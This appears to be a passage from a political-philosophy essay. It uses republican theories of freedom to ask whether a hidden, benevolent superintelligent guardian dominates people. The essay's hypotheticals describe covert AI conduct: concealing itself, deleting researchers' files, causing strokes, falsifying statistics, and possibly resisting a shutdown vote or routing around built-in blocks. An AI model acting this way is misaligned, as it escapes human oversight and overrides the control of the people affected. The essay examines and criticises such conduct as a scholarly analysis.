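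These arguments also apply to a guardian that asks for consent once. Suppose it revealed itself for a day, won a unanimous vote, and then erased everyone's memory of it. The voters would have consented as fully as anyone can, but they would be in the same position as the foreigner in Rome. Contestation is better than consent here because people can still use it after the decision and don't all have to agree first.

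### What popular control requires

Pettit argues that people control the state only if their influence on it is equally shared, unconditioned (not dependent on the rulers' goodwill) and effective. The guardian fails the second condition, however accurately it predicts people's wishes.

It also fails because the guardian is hidden. In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba draws attention to Pettit's distinction between influence and control. To control a process, people must use their influence to push it towards a result they seek, so that they make a "designed difference". A patient's fever affects what her doctor prescribes, but she does not direct the doctor by having it. Similarly, a man whose worries about pandemics lead the guardian to delete some laboratory files has influenced it, but he could not have been trying to, because he has never heard of it. So even a guardian that could not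 stop following people's wishes would not be under their control in this sense while it remained hidden.

A defender might reply that real democracies do badly on these conditions too, and Dzoba would partly agree. He borrows an example from Jonathan Still, who imagined a city that elects five councillors from districts of 20,000 voters each. Two opposing groups have 36,000 voters each. One group has 12,000 in each of three districts, so it wins three seats and controls the council. The other has 7,000 in each of four districts and 8,000 in the fifth, and wins no seats. Everyone has one vote, but the two groups do not have equal influence. Dzoba would replace such districts with larger ones that elect several members by ranked voting. He also points out that elected legislators have a more active kind of influence than the people who vote for them.

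The guardian could easily give all 72,000 of these voters the same weight, so it may do better on equality than many elected governments. But the losing group can work out from the district map why it keeps losing, and campaign for a different one. Pettit treats his conditions as an ideal that existing states meet only partly and can move towards. People under the guardian cannot move towards that ideal because they don't know there is anything to reform.

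### Confining people, singling them out and choosing the laws

In 2026 Pettit listed three powers that would let a state dominate its citizens. It might have a *corralling* power to confine them within its borders, a *discriminatory* power to treat people in similar cases differently if it likes, or a *discretionary* power to choose at will which laws to impose on everybody. A state with discretionary power can dominate its citizens even if it lets them leave and applies its laws evenly.

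Pettit does not blame states for everyone having to live under one. Nobody designed the system of states, and a state that gave up its power would only leave its people and territory for others to take over. A state does confine its citizens if it stops them from leaving, but they can prevent this by upholding a constitutional right to leave. People under the guardian have nowhere to go because its power extends everywhere. A defender could say that the guardian is in the same position as a state, because someone might build a worse superintelligence if it withdrew. If so, that may excuse the guardian for staying but not for the way it rules, just as Pettit's point about states does not excuse dictatorships.

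Citizens need the rule of law to deny a state discriminatory power. The state must make general and fairly stable laws, make them known, and apply them uniformly. Pettit thinks this probably also requires dividing power, at least by keeping the courts independent. The guardian deals with people one at a time, for example by causing a stroke or making a file disappear. It may treat like cases alike more consistently than any court does, but it decides which cases are alike, and no independent court can tell it that it has made a mistake.

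A guardian can have discretionary power without passing laws. Suppose a parliament votes to fund research into viruses that kill crop pests, and the guardian diverts the money. Voters still control the parliament, but it can no longer ensure that its decisions are carried out. Even if the guardian never intervenes, every law that people pass takes effect only because the guardian lets it. The guardian therefore has uncontrolled power and also weakens people's control over their own government.

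### Selection and contestation

Citizens can limit a state's discretion by selecting the people who run it. Pettit favours elections for those with general powers, such as legislators, and open, accountable appointment for those with a narrow task, such as judges or the officials who set interest rates. He values elections because they remind people that officials are their servants, and because people who take part in them sincerely have to defend the freedom of speech and association they rely on. He does not claim that elections find the best candidates. If selection matters mainly for the reasons he gives, it is irrelevant that the guardian might be a better ruler than anyone people would elect.

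They can also contest what officials do, which requires freedom of speech and association, information about the government's performance, and somewhere to take a challenge, such as the courts, the media or the streets. Pettit adds that every legal system leaves room for civil disobedience. Someone who openly breaks a law and accepts the punishment can show that she wants the law changed without rejecting the state that made it.

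Two hypothetical researchers work on viruses that kill crop pests. One lives under an ordinary state, which decides that her method is too dangerous and orders her to stop. She can read the order, challenge it in court, take her case to the newspapers or campaign for a different government. As a last resort, she can keep working openly and let the police arrest her. Her resistance may fail, and perhaps it should if the method is dangerous.

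The other researcher lives under the hidden guardian. She loses her files to what looks like a disk failure, and then her grant to what looks like a change in the funder's priorities. She has no decision to challenge, no forum to take it to, and no way to tell the guardian's policy from an accident. She can't disobey, because nobody has ordered her to do anything. If she suspects foul play, she will probably suspect a rival or the funder, and may spend years pursuing people who did nothing wrong.

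Pettit thinks contestation depends partly on independent bodies such as a statistics bureau. If the bureau noticed that laboratories working on pest viruses lost their data six times as often as other laboratories, the guardian could stay hidden only by altering the figures or arranging a convincing explanation for them. Doing so would damage the institutions that people use to keep watch on their human rulers.

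### The tough-luck test

Pettit's tough-luck test is meant to show whether people have enough control over their state. Every public decision disappoints somebody. Pettit gives the example of people who learn that the state will build a prison in their backyard. The state passes the test if they have good reason to think this was just bad luck, and not necessarily the work of hostile or indifferent officials. It can pass even if some official did dislike them, so long as the system of shared control would have led to the same decision anyway. The neighbours don't have to believe it was bad luck, and they can go on campaigning against the prison.

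Pettit compares an unwelcome decision under such a system to a natural accident, which people may regret without resenting anyone. The second researcher also resents nobody, but only because the guardian has misled her into thinking she had an accident. Her lack of resentment therefore does not show that the guardian passes the test better than any state does, as a defender might conclude. The neighbours should become more confident that they were merely unlucky if they find out more about how the state chose the site, whereas the researcher will stop believing it was luck if she finds out more about how she lost her files.

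A better defence is that the guardian is neither hostile nor indifferent, so even a researcher who knew everything could think it was bad luck that her method was the dangerous one. This is true of the guardian's motives, but good motives aren't enough to pass Pettit's test. The neighbours can rely on a system of control that would restrain hostile officials, whereas the researcher can rely only on the guardian's character. People who think a ruler's good character is enough will find the test too strict, and the guardian's failure to pass it won't change their minds, because Pettit designed it to measure control.

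### What hiding causes and what superior ability causes

The second researcher's troubles come mostly from the guardian's hiding, so a defender might suggest that it should simply come out into the open. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, from April 2026, helps to show how much this would achieve, because it considers a superintelligence whose role in government is public. Rost imposes five conditions on it:

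1. The system is far more capable than any human being or institution across many areas of government, and it has a defined role within a structure that has several levels.
2. A constitution limits its authority to a specified area, such as monitoring threats to human survival.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
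5. Its authority lapses unless they regularly renew it.

Rost also assumes that there is only one system and that it at least tries to do its job. He assesses it on six dimensions. The table gives his results, and the last column adds what would change if the system were hidden.

| Dimension | What people need | Result for the open system | What hiding adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons for its authority that they can assess | Structural failure, needs new theory | It gives no reasons |
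| Accountability | Explanations, and penalties if it does badly | Failure that technical progress might fix | Nobody asks it to explain |
| Corrigibility | A way to correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might fix | Nobody knows there is anything to shut down |
| Non-domination | A way to contest and constrain its decisions | Structural failure, needs new theory | Nobody knows of a decision to contest |
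| Subsidiarity | Assurance that it acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure, better institutions might fix it | Nobody notices when it goes too far |
| Resilience | A government that can carry on if it breaks down | Structural failure, better institutions might fix it | Nobody prepares for a breakdown |

Rost defines a structural failure as one that would persist however people built the system. On subsidiarity, he expects the system's authority to keep growing. Legislatures would give it new tasks because it had done well at earlier ones, and if it exceeded its powers in a crisis, people would probably approve afterwards. On resilience, he objects that so much would depend on a single system. Designers of institutions already know how to think about both kinds of problem. For example, independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the system's authority,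 and a second system could share the work.

The failure of legitimacy depends on a distinction between reasoning that people are not shown and reasoning they could never follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept the method a trade secret. The developer could have solved that problem by publishing the method. A superintelligence might publish everything and still reason in ways no human could follow, so citizens could not judge whether its reasons were good. Rost accepts that if the difficulty were only a lack of tools for interpreting the system, this failure would no longer need new theory.

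Rost also argues that checks which normally work separately would fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, its officials still have to testify before legislators, who can replace its leaders, so the other checks may make up for the weak one. With a superintelligence, every check depends on people being able to judge how well the system is doing. If they can't, its explanations, its testimony and the threat of replacing it all become less useful.

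One could object that these results were inevitable, because Rost applied tests from democratic theory to something he had defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that an institution can pass them, but not that a superintelligence ever could.

Rost calls for new theory on non-domination because people could not assess what they were contesting. But people may not always need to understand something that well to contest it. A patient can refuse an operation without understanding the surgeon's reasons, and neighbours can oppose a prison without knowing any criminology. They need to know roughly what will happen to them and have the power to stop it. This control would be crude, and people would sometimes use it to stop a superintelligence from preventing a disaster. To improve on it, new theory would have to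 explain how people could tell whether an intervention they do not understand is justified or abusive.

Two variations on the case separate the effects of hiding from those of ability. If the guardian announced itself but kept all its power, the researcher would know who deleted her files and could object in public. But nobody could make the guardian restore them, and nobody may be able to check its claim that her method would have led to a pandemic. If the guardian instead stayed hidden but was only as capable as a human intelligence agency, she would still not know of any decision to challenge. However, a journalist might discover the guardian, and a court could then shut it down. Officials who knew about it could also oversee it on everyone's behalf, as the German commission did with secret surveillance.

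People cannot challenge a hidden guardian's decisions because they do not know there are any. Even if they knew, the guardian's superior ability would prevent them from judging those decisions or enforcing their answer. That ability also makes the hiding more serious, since no human agency could expect to keep a secret from everyone for centuries.

### Partial remedies

A defender might accept all this and try to give people some control while preserving at least part of the secrecy.

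The guardian could reveal itself to a committee of, say, nine people, who would read its plans and could object to them. If it followed their objections only because it chose to, their influence would still depend on its goodwill. If they could stop it, their influence would be unconditioned and effective, but far from equally shared. Everybody else would depend on nine people they had never heard of, who could forbid the guardian to protect a country they disliked, or sell its protection. The officials who oversaw German surveillance had much less freedom, because the public knew about them and the members of parliament among them faced elections.

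The nine would be less powerful if they could only switch the guardian off completely. They would then be like Pettit's lifesavers, who have plans for a few emergencies and can't make new ones. They couldn't choose their victims by blocking one rescue at a time, and ending all the guardian's protection would endanger them too. But they could still threaten to use the switch, and nobody outside the committee could remove them.

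The guardian could publish a charter stating when it will interfere, and conceal only what it is. This would meet the requirement that people know the rules that apply to them, and people could argue about those rules. But they could not check whether the guardian followed the charter, or make it accept amendments. A public complaints office would give them a forum, but the guardian would still decide what to do about the complaints. The charter would also make ordinary misfortune harder to live with, since anyone whose file disappeared or whose father died might wonder whether the guardian was responsible. The charter would not give anyone else authority over people, but impostors could exploit it. A government could ruin a journalist and let people believe that the guardian had done it, and anybody could claim to speak for the guardian.

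Another possibility is to disclose each intervention after a delay of, say, thirty years. This would give people information they need to contest the guardian's actions, and they could use it to demand different rules for the future. The information would come too late for many of those affected, and the guardian cannot reverse a fatal stroke. The first disclosure would also reveal to everybody that the guardian existed, and after that only its recent actions would be secret.

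Delayed disclosure would leave the guardian in power without obviously creating new masters, and it would at least let people judge the guardian by its record. Rost discusses Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. To judge this, people don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, but they do need to compare its results with what would have happened otherwise. A superintelligence makes that comparison difficult because it changes the course of events and may also be able to influence the measures people use to judge it. If the guardian claimed to have prevented forty pandemics, people would have little evidence beyond its own account.

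A public power to suspend the guardian would give people the most control. If everyone could vote every five years on whether it may continue, and it had to stop if it lost, people's influence would be equally shared and, at least on this question, effective. Republicans would also deny that the voters had become a new master, since a vote to suspend the guardian gives them no plan for attacking any particular person. But the vote would do little to help the researcher, because a large majority might be glad to keep the guardian however it had treated her. She would also need a court that could make it answer her complaint.

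Whether the vote gave people control would depend on why the guardian obeyed it. Rost suggests that a superintelligence might let people shut it down because it valued accepting correction, because it concluded that keeping people's trust helped it govern, because its design made resistance impossible, or because it was not capable enough to resist. Republicans can rely only on the last two reasons, because otherwise the vote counts only for as long as the guardian wants it to. Rost thinks nobody has yet shown how to design a system this capable so that it cannot resist, and a guardian too weak to resist would no longer be the one its defenders describe.

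Rost compares such a system to a Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost argues that this arrangement worked because a dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans and would have faced consequences for refusing to leave. A superintelligence might likewise resign after losing a vote, but nobody could force it to.

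Even if the vote were binding, people might depend on the guardian so heavily that they never dared to use their vote. After fifty years without a pandemic, they might have closed the laboratories and agencies that used to watch for one. They could suspend the guardian for a month every year to make sure they could still manage without it. To do this, they would have to know about the guardian and accept that some of the disasters it normally prevents would happen during that month.

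## The reply that abuse is too improbable to matter

These remedies would hardly be worth the trouble if people had almost nothing to fear from the guardian. Some philosophers think a person is unfree only in proportion to how likely others are to interfere with her. If they are right, a guardian that is almost certain never to abuse its power leaves people almost wholly free. Premise 4 is then false, because the guardian's reliability can secure people's freedom, which republicans say only a check on power can do.

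### Freedom measured by likelihood

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson defended a view of this kind in 2007, and Laborde groups them with Carter and Kramer. On this view, rogue police officers, muggers and enraged spouses could attack anyone at any time, but under the rule of law an attack is so unlikely that we should ignore it when we work out how free people are.

Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* that we measure freedom by asking, for each set of actions, how probable it is that someone would stop a person who tried to perform it. Suppose a nurse wants to report a mistake at her hospital and keep her job, but there is a 30% chance that the managers would dismiss her for reporting it. Roughly speaking, the combination of reporting and staying employed then counts for seven-tenths of what it would if she were safe. This is true even if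 she never reports anything, so the managers' power affects the measurement even when they don't use it.

Carter concludes that the two theories agree about how free people are, even though they define freedom differently. He calls this the "equivalent-judgments thesis", and *The Republican Dilemma* (Moen 2020) examines it. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes Carter as saying that dominated people are less free because, other things being equal, they are more likely to suffer constraints. He presents this as an empirical fact, and for slaves and unprotected workers it plainly is one. The hidden guardian is an exception because it has complete power over people and almost no chance of abusing it. If the two theories disagree about any case, they should disagree about this one.

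### The gentle giant

Kramer's best-known example is an exception of the same kind. A giant lives near a village and is strong enough to rule it as a tyrant, but he prefers to live alone in a cave and loathes the thought of dealing with other people. The villagers know this and go about their lives without fear. Kramer puts the chance that the giant will interfere with them at "effectively zero". He concludes that the giant counts as a dominator by Pettit's criteria but does not significantly reduce anyone's freedom. Quentin Skinner disagrees, and says that the community is "wholly enslaved" if the giant could interfere at will and with impunity.

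The villagers know about the giant and could at least post a lookout near his cave, but people don't know about the guardian. The giant also leaves the villagers alone because they don't interest him, whereas the guardian watches people constantly and is ready to act. The giant's temperament would have to change before he troubled anyone, but the guardian would only have to change its mind about what people would accept. These differences do not refute the reply, because it assumes that a harmful change of mind is just as unlikely as a change in the giant's temperament.

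Moen uses the village to test Carter's thesis. If the villagers set up institutions to restrain the giant, the institutions prevent nothing that would have happened, since he was never going to interfere. But they do take options away from the giant and from the villagers who have to maintain them. Carter and Kramer would say the village has become slightly less free, while Skinner would say it is only now free.

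So the theories disagree if republicans follow Skinner, but Moen doubts that Pettit can follow him. The villagers seem to have no good reason to fear the giant or defer to him, so they pass Pettit's eyeball test. They could also reasonably object to institutions that only reduce what they can do, and imposing those institutions would then be uncontrolled interference by Pettit's own standard. Moen concludes that Pettit's theory leads to the same judgements as Carter's. Republicans could avoid this by demanding much stronger protection, even if this left people able to do less. But Moen thinks such a theory would require shaping citizens' preferences more than a modern society with many ways of life could accept.

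Lovett and Pettit suggest that the eyeball test works like checking whether a child's spots have gone, which shows that she is over the measles only if we already know that she had it. Similarly, the eyeball test shows whether people have enough protection against someone who has power over them. The villagers are calm because of the giant's temperament, not because they are protected, so on this reading their calm doesn't show that they are free, just as a lack of spots in the first days of measles doesn't show that a child has recovered. This keeps the test from giving the wrong answer about the giant, but it also means that the test can't help persuade anyone who doubts that a harmless power threatens freedom.

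### Two per cent against one in a billion

Some invented figures show the strength of the reliability reply. Imagine a country of ten million people whose government wrongly interferes with 2% of them every year, for example by detaining the wrong person or refusing a permit out of spite. People can sue this government, campaign against it and vote it out. Imagine also a guardian with a one-in-a-billion chance each year of abusing its power, in which case it would interfere with everyone.

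The government wrongs 200,000 people a year. The guardian's expected number of victims is 0.01 a year, which is 20 million times fewer. If each year's risk is independent, someone who lives for eighty years has about an 80% chance of being wronged by the government at least once, and about a one in 12.5 million chance of being betrayed by the guardian.

A betrayal by the guardian would be far worse than a wrongful detention, but this hardly changes the result. Suppose a person wronged by the government loses 1% of her options for a year, while the guardian's victims would lose all of theirs. Each person then loses an average of 0.02% of her options a year to the government. The guardian's tyranny would have to last 200,000 years for the expected loss from it to be as high.

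People under the guardian would still have a human government, so they don't have to choose between the two. If the guardian quietly prevented one in twenty of the government's wrongs, it would spare 10,000 people a year. On the probability view, it would therefore make people freer.

We can question these figures without accepting the republican theory. People can estimate the government's 2% by studying complaints and court cases, but no record of good behaviour could be long enough to establish a figure of one in a billion. If the yearly chance of abuse were 0.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of a thousand years without any. People would need about three billion years of good behaviour to rule out a yearly chance above one in a billion with the same confidence. The figure would have to come from knowing how the guardian works, and nobody under a hidden guardian knows that. Still, someone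 making the reply can stipulate the figure and ask what would follow if it were true.

The example also counts only wrongful interference. Carter and Kramer count every act that physically prevents someone from doing something, whether or not it is justified. On their account, a guardian that deletes a researcher's files with good intentions certainly reduces her freedom, however unlikely it is to abuse its power. Leaving such cases out would make freedom depend on a moral judgement about which interventions are wrongful, which Carter and Kramer want to avoid. They could count these cases and still favour the guardian, since governments also tax and imprison people on a much larger scale. The guardian that never acts avoids the problem almost entirely, although it would still have to stop anyone who was about to discover it.

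### Where republicans use probability

Pettit replied to Goodin and Jackson in "Freedom and Probability" (2008). Moen reports that Pettit agreed it would be "utterly irrational" to demand protection that makes interference impossible. Protection has to make the consequences of interfering bad enough to deter people. So republicans also care about probability, but a different one. Lovett and Pettit explain that protecting someone means making interference improbable whatever the powerful party is inclined to do, even if a hostile inclination is itself very unlikely.

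We can split the invented figures to show the difference.

| In a given year | Contestable government | Hidden guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is inclined to wrong a given person | 20% | One in a billion |
| Chance that something stops it if it is so inclined | 90% | 0% |
| Chance that it wrongs her | 2% | One in a billion |

The reliability reply is based on the bottom row, where the guardian does far better, but republicans judge the guardian by the middle row, where it does as badly as possible.

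The government could halve its 2% rate of abuse if better courts stopped 95% of its attempts, or if its officials became half as inclined to make them. Either change would spare 100,000 people a year, and on the probability view they are equal gains in freedom. Republicans think only better courts would make people less dominated, because milder officials could become harsh again whenever they liked. People who think the two changes are equally good for freedom have little reason to be republicans.

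Bryan (2021) explains in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* that the same article already distinguished agents that exist, which dominate people however unlikely they are to interfere, from agents that might only come to exist. In 2026 Pettit restated the distinction to answer Kolodny, who had called republicans "possibilists" and accused them of complaining about what happens in some imaginary world. Pettit replies that when it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with someone, the agent's power is a fact about the actual world, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. He distinguishes this from the possibility *that* such an agent will appear one day. In both cases people should worry about interference in proportion to how likely it is. But when the agent exists, they also have a reason to object to its power, and this reason does not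 weaken as interference becomes less likely.

Suppose there is no guardian, but each year there is a one-in-a-billion chance that someone will build a cruel superintelligence that takes control of everything. Suppose instead that a kind guardian exists and has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of turning cruel. People face the same risk of the same disaster in both cases, but on Pettit's view they have a master only in the second.

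The distinction shows that republicans are not complaining about imaginary worlds, but it doesn't show that people have much reason to object to a power when there is practically no danger of its use. The rival account can also explain why they might think they do. According to Carter and Shnayderman, Kramer points out that anyone who wants to make oppression less likely should usually stop people from acquiring the means to oppress. If that is right, distrust of unchecked power is a sensible habit, and we may still feel it in the rare case where the power is safe, just as people feel nervous on a glass floor they know will hold them. Carter and Shnayderman report that defenders of the probability view regard such cases as highly unrealistic. If one did occur, they say, the person's position would not be precarious, so there would be no reason to call her unfree.

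Republicans can say that the slave's complaint never rested on the risk that his kindly master would change. He objects to needing permission, and he would still need it if he knew that the master would always give it. I think the two sides simply disagree here, and the invented figures can't settle the disagreement because both sides accept them.

### Three masters and a village well

Some republicans say that the improbability of abuse does not matter. Simpson objects that on their view everybody is always dominated by the people around them, because many improbable things could happen to anyone.

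Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together interfere with him. In the first version, one master is ready to interfere, but the other two are kind and refuse to help. Simpson thinks that the two kind masters plainly dominate the slave, since he would be in trouble if either had a change of heart. In the second version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that they still dominate him, because he would still be wise to stay on good terms with them. The only difference is what one master wants, and republicans say that a master's wishes cannot make anyone free.

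A more realistic pair of cases concerns a Dalit, a member of the castes once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. In the first case, an angry Brahmin is looking for somebody to help attack him. The Dalit is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker, but he depends on the other villagers to refuse to help. In the second case, everyone in the village has come to reject the caste system, and he draws his water without thinking about danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, so if freedom requires a check outside their wills, he is no freer than before.

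Simpson thinks the same is true of anyone who lives among other people, including kings and generals. It would be true even in a society of saints, because only their goodness would stop them from joining forces against someone.

Republicans can't simply deny that people have any joint power before they organize, because their theory of the state relies on such a power. Citizens are supposed to control the government by being able to resist it, and no citizen can carry out a revolution alone. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers who see a swimmer in difficulty and could reach him by forming a human chain. They can save him, even though nobody has linked arms yet. But if unorganized citizens have the power to resist a government, unorganized neighbours seem to have the power to attack one of them, and if citizens lack that power, the state dominates everyone.

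Simpson's own solution is to drop the demand for an external check. He holds that people with strong enough internal restraints do not threaten anyone's freedom, and that a free society therefore depends on its citizens' virtue. A defender of the guardian could extend this conclusion from human citizens to the guardian, which is more reliable than any of them. Republicans therefore have to answer Simpson's argument about citizens to maintain their objection to the guardian.

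### Teams without a plan

Lovett and Pettit answer that a group has the power to interfere only if its members would know of one another's wishes and could see how to act on them. This is why the jogger's neighbours usually don't dominate her. The three kind masters may lack this knowledge too. They might easily acquire it, so the slave could have good reason to be afraid, but he would be afraid of a power they were likely to gain and did not yet have.

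Citizens can meet these conditions in resisting their government. In a healthy democracy, everyone knows that people who protest an abuse can expect others to support them. Lovett and Pettit admit that this may fail where the authorities frighten people or where people have stopped caring about politics. The answer to Simpson therefore depends on how a society works, and some democracies may lack the popular control that republicans want.

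Kolodny restated the objection in 2023. He asks whether you would suffer interference if every other will, including corporate and artificial ones, set out to interfere with you. The answer seems to be yes, so domination looks inescapable. He also argues that if the people can restrain the state, they can use it against someone just by ceasing to restrain it.

Pettit replies that this treats the people as a body that makes plans, like his local council, when they are a team that follows ready-made ones, like his lifesavers. A constitution gives citizens plans for electing legislators and challenging officials, but none for persecuting a particular person or for all ceasing to restrain the state at once. Pettit finds the same mistake in the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie, who argued that because people keep a despot in power by obeying him, they must be able to bring him down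 by stopping. Each would have to expect the others to stop too, and they may have no plan that would lead them to expect this.

Kolodny replies, first, that a group's ignorance of its own strength is hardly an external constraint on it and, second, that its members would probably discover that strength eventually. Pettit accepts the second point but says it shows only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists. He dismisses the first as irrelevant, which seems too quick. If the jogger is free only because her neighbours don't know what they could do together, a few conversations among them could end her freedom, and she would have no say in whether those conversations happened. Pettit can still say that ignorance, unlike kindness, takes away an ability. But republicans who want freedom to be secure should not be satisfied with freedom that depends on other people's ignorance.

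### The mob and the guardian

Suppose the chance that the jogger's neighbours will join forces and attack her this year is one in a million. That is a thousand times the chance that the guardian will abuse its power, so it can look like a double standard when republicans say that the guardian dominates her and the neighbours don't.

The improbability of abuse does not answer the objection, because republicans classify a power by what else would have to change if its holder wanted to use it, not by how likely the holder is to use it. Two neighbours who each wanted to attack a jogger would still have to find each other, make a plan and avoid the police. The superintelligence would have nothing left to arrange, because it needs no accomplice, knows what it can do and makes its own plans. It may be extremely unlikely to turn hostile, but a change of mind would be enough for it to abuse its power.

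Simpson would agree that a power like the guardian's is the simplest case of domination, if unchecked power is domination at all. He and Pettit disagree about whether groups that have not yet organized can also dominate people. If Simpson were right about these groups, people would have many more masters, and the guardian would still be one of them. The guardian avoids the charge of domination only if we also accept, as Simpson does, internal restraints in place of external ones.

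Republicans have another way to avoid the conclusion that everyone is dominated, but it doesn't excuse the guardian either. Carter and Shnayderman point out that a man's wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife while he slept, and that any driver could run over a pedestrian. Both examples involve a single agent who knows what they can do. They are aimed at Christian List and Laura Valentini, who hold that freedom requires the absence of every constraint across a range of possible circumstances. Carter and Shnayderman grant that Pettit can avoid the problem, because he objects to power that people can use with impunity, and the law punishes murder. His objection still applies to the guardian, because nobody could punish it.

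The law doesn't punish every murderer, however, so the protection it gives is also a matter of probability. As Moen explains, Pettit holds that an unpunished crime need not make people unfree if it is a chance event and does not reveal "a systematic vulnerability". He gives no figure for how likely punishment has to be, and says we must judge this intuitively in each society. A defender of the guardian can then ask why a 90% chance of punishment is enough when a 99.9999999% chance of good behaviour is not.

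The first percentage is the chance that someone else will punish a wrongdoer, which is zero if the wrongdoer is the guardian. The second is the chance that the guardian will not do wrong. Republicans can therefore consistently dismiss the threat of a mob because it is improbable and still object to the guardian even though its betrayal is improbable. But they must accept that people can be safer with a master than with neighbours who have no power over them, and that someone who cares only about safety should then prefer the master.

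### The general's missiles

The people in the guardian's power are also unaware of it, so some people doubt that such a remote danger could affect their freedom. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined an ex-Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. The general never thought of firing them, and the people he could have killed had never heard of him. Gaus accepted that he himself had been a little less secure than he thought, but it seemed absurd to him to say that he had also been less free and became freer when the general gave the missiles up.

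Some republicans agree with Gaus about this case. Lovett (2010) and Christopher McCammon hold that domination requires a social relationship in which people take one another into account when they decide what to do. On this view too, the hidden guardian would not dominate anyone, because people can't take account of something they have never heard of. Bryan rejects the requirement. Dominated people often adjust their behaviour to suit the powerful, but Bryan regards this as a common symptom of domination rather than part of what domination is.

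Bryan therefore accepts that the general made people unfree. He limits the claim to interference that is intentional and threatens someone's standing as a citizen, and he excludes far-fetched possibilities, such as a change in the laws of nature or in basic human psychology. A defender might say that a cruel guardian is equally far-fetched, because it would need a completely different character. Bryan's treatment of the general suggests otherwise, since he says the general's harmless disposition is robust but still counts the general as a threat to freedom.

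Bryan then argues that this conclusion is less absurd than Gaus thinks, because it shows where institutions are weak. The general could keep his missiles only because governments had failed to regulate weapons properly and enforce the law. Better tracking of old weapons and closer international cooperation would deal with him and with many similar threats. Paul Sagar thought it absurd that OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, could make everyone in the world unfree just by being able to raise its prices sharply. Bryan similarly treats this power as a reason to regulate global markets better. He admits that such protections might leave citizens with fewer decisions to make for themselves, which republicans should also worry about.

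This approach works less well for people who already live under a guardian, because no institution could disarm it the way inspectors could take away the general's missiles. Institutions could help only earlier, by preventing anyone from building a system that people could not control. At that stage even Pettit would weigh the danger by its probability, but the relevant probability would be the chance that someone builds such a system. That chance could be high even if the system, once built, had only a one-in-a-billion chance of turning on people.

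## The reply that the guardian is incapable of abuse

A guardian with a one-in-a-billion chance of abusing people is still able to abuse them, which is all the republican objection requires. Its defenders can make the stronger claim that the guardian is incapable of abusing its power. They can then accept premise 4, which concerns only kindness and reliability, and deny premise 2. A man with no arms cannot strangle anyone, even if he wants to. If the guardian is similarly unable to abuse people, it has no power over them for republicans to object to.

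### Three dam keepers

Whether this reply works depends on what makes the abuse impossible. Suppose three valleys each lie below a dam with a keeper, and opening a dam's gates would drown everyone in the valley below. Marta's gates have rusted shut. Tomas's gates work, but the wheel that opens them is at the top of a tower, and he is too afraid of heights to climb it. Irene's gates work and heights don't bother her, but she is so conscientious that she would never open them. People in all three valleys might say that their keeper "couldn't" flood them.

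Marta has no power to flood her valley because she lacks the means. Irene has the power and always decides against using it. Calling her incapable of murder praises her character, but she could still flood the valley within hours if she changed her mind. Tomas is harder to classify. His gates work and he is physically able to climb the ladder, but he can't bring himself to do it, and because he knows this, he can't seriously intend to open the gates.

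The hidden guardian has the means to abuse people. Its designers could withhold some of them, but it needs mostly the same abilities to rescue people as it would to abuse them. If it can give a future dictator a stroke, for example, it can give one to anyone. Its defenders therefore have to show that it is like Tomas, and republicans will suspect that it is like Irene.

### The phobia exception

Pettit seems to have left room for people like Tomas. According to Simpson, Pettit's chapter *Republican Freedom* (2008) requires that a check on a powerful person's will either come from outside that person or disable them from within, as a phobia does. Pettit's wording was stricter four years later, in *On the People's Terms*. In the passage Simpson quotes, he allows for checks that put interference "cognitively off the menu", as a custom might if it were so strong that a rich man never thought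 of horsewhipping a waiter. That phrase could describe any mind to which abuse never occurs, but Pettit uses it there for an effect of external checks, so the phobia gives a defender of the guardian better support.

Pettit accepts that a fact about someone's mind can take away a power, since he thinks a woman who hasn't heard about her inheritance does not yet dominate her neighbours. By the same reasoning, a guardian that wrongly believed its designers had blocked it from harming people would have no power to harm them. But those people would be free only until the guardian tested that belief.

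The guardian would have to think about abusive interventions, because it must ask whether people would consent to each intervention it considers, and they would refuse many of them. To decide against silencing a troublesome politician, for example, it must first consider doing so. Its incapacity would therefore have to be like that of Tomas, who can picture himself at the top of the ladder but cannot climb it.

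The phobia exception is risky for republicans because it might also cover a master too gentle to bring himself to whip anybody. His slave would then be free, at least from whipping, and the example of the kindly master would fail for the kindest masters. Simpson gives the example of a Dalit at a village well, where the villagers have come to reject the caste system. He says Pettit would have to hold that their new convictions do not make them incapable of interfering, since they could give up those convictions as easily as a master could give up her benevolence.

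The two kinds of case seem to differ in whether the obstacle would remain if the person decided to go ahead. Tomas might decide on Monday night to flood the valley and still be unable to climb the ladder on Tuesday. His phobia is inside his head, but it restrains his will much as a locked door would. If Irene decided to overrule her conscience, it would no longer hold her back.

Tomas's phobia restrains him only if he has no way round it. If he can send his nephew up the ladder or have the phobia treated, people in the valley still depend on his not wanting to. A superintelligence would have many more ways round a block. It might rewrite its own program, build a second system without the block, or persuade a person to do what it could not. The incapacity protects people only if the guardian is also unable to intend any of these steps.

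### A permission that nobody could refuse

Sparrow considers a machine that never wants to harm people or change its own motives. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty "to their limits", but concludes that the machine would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He thinks people would be free only if the machine *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to.

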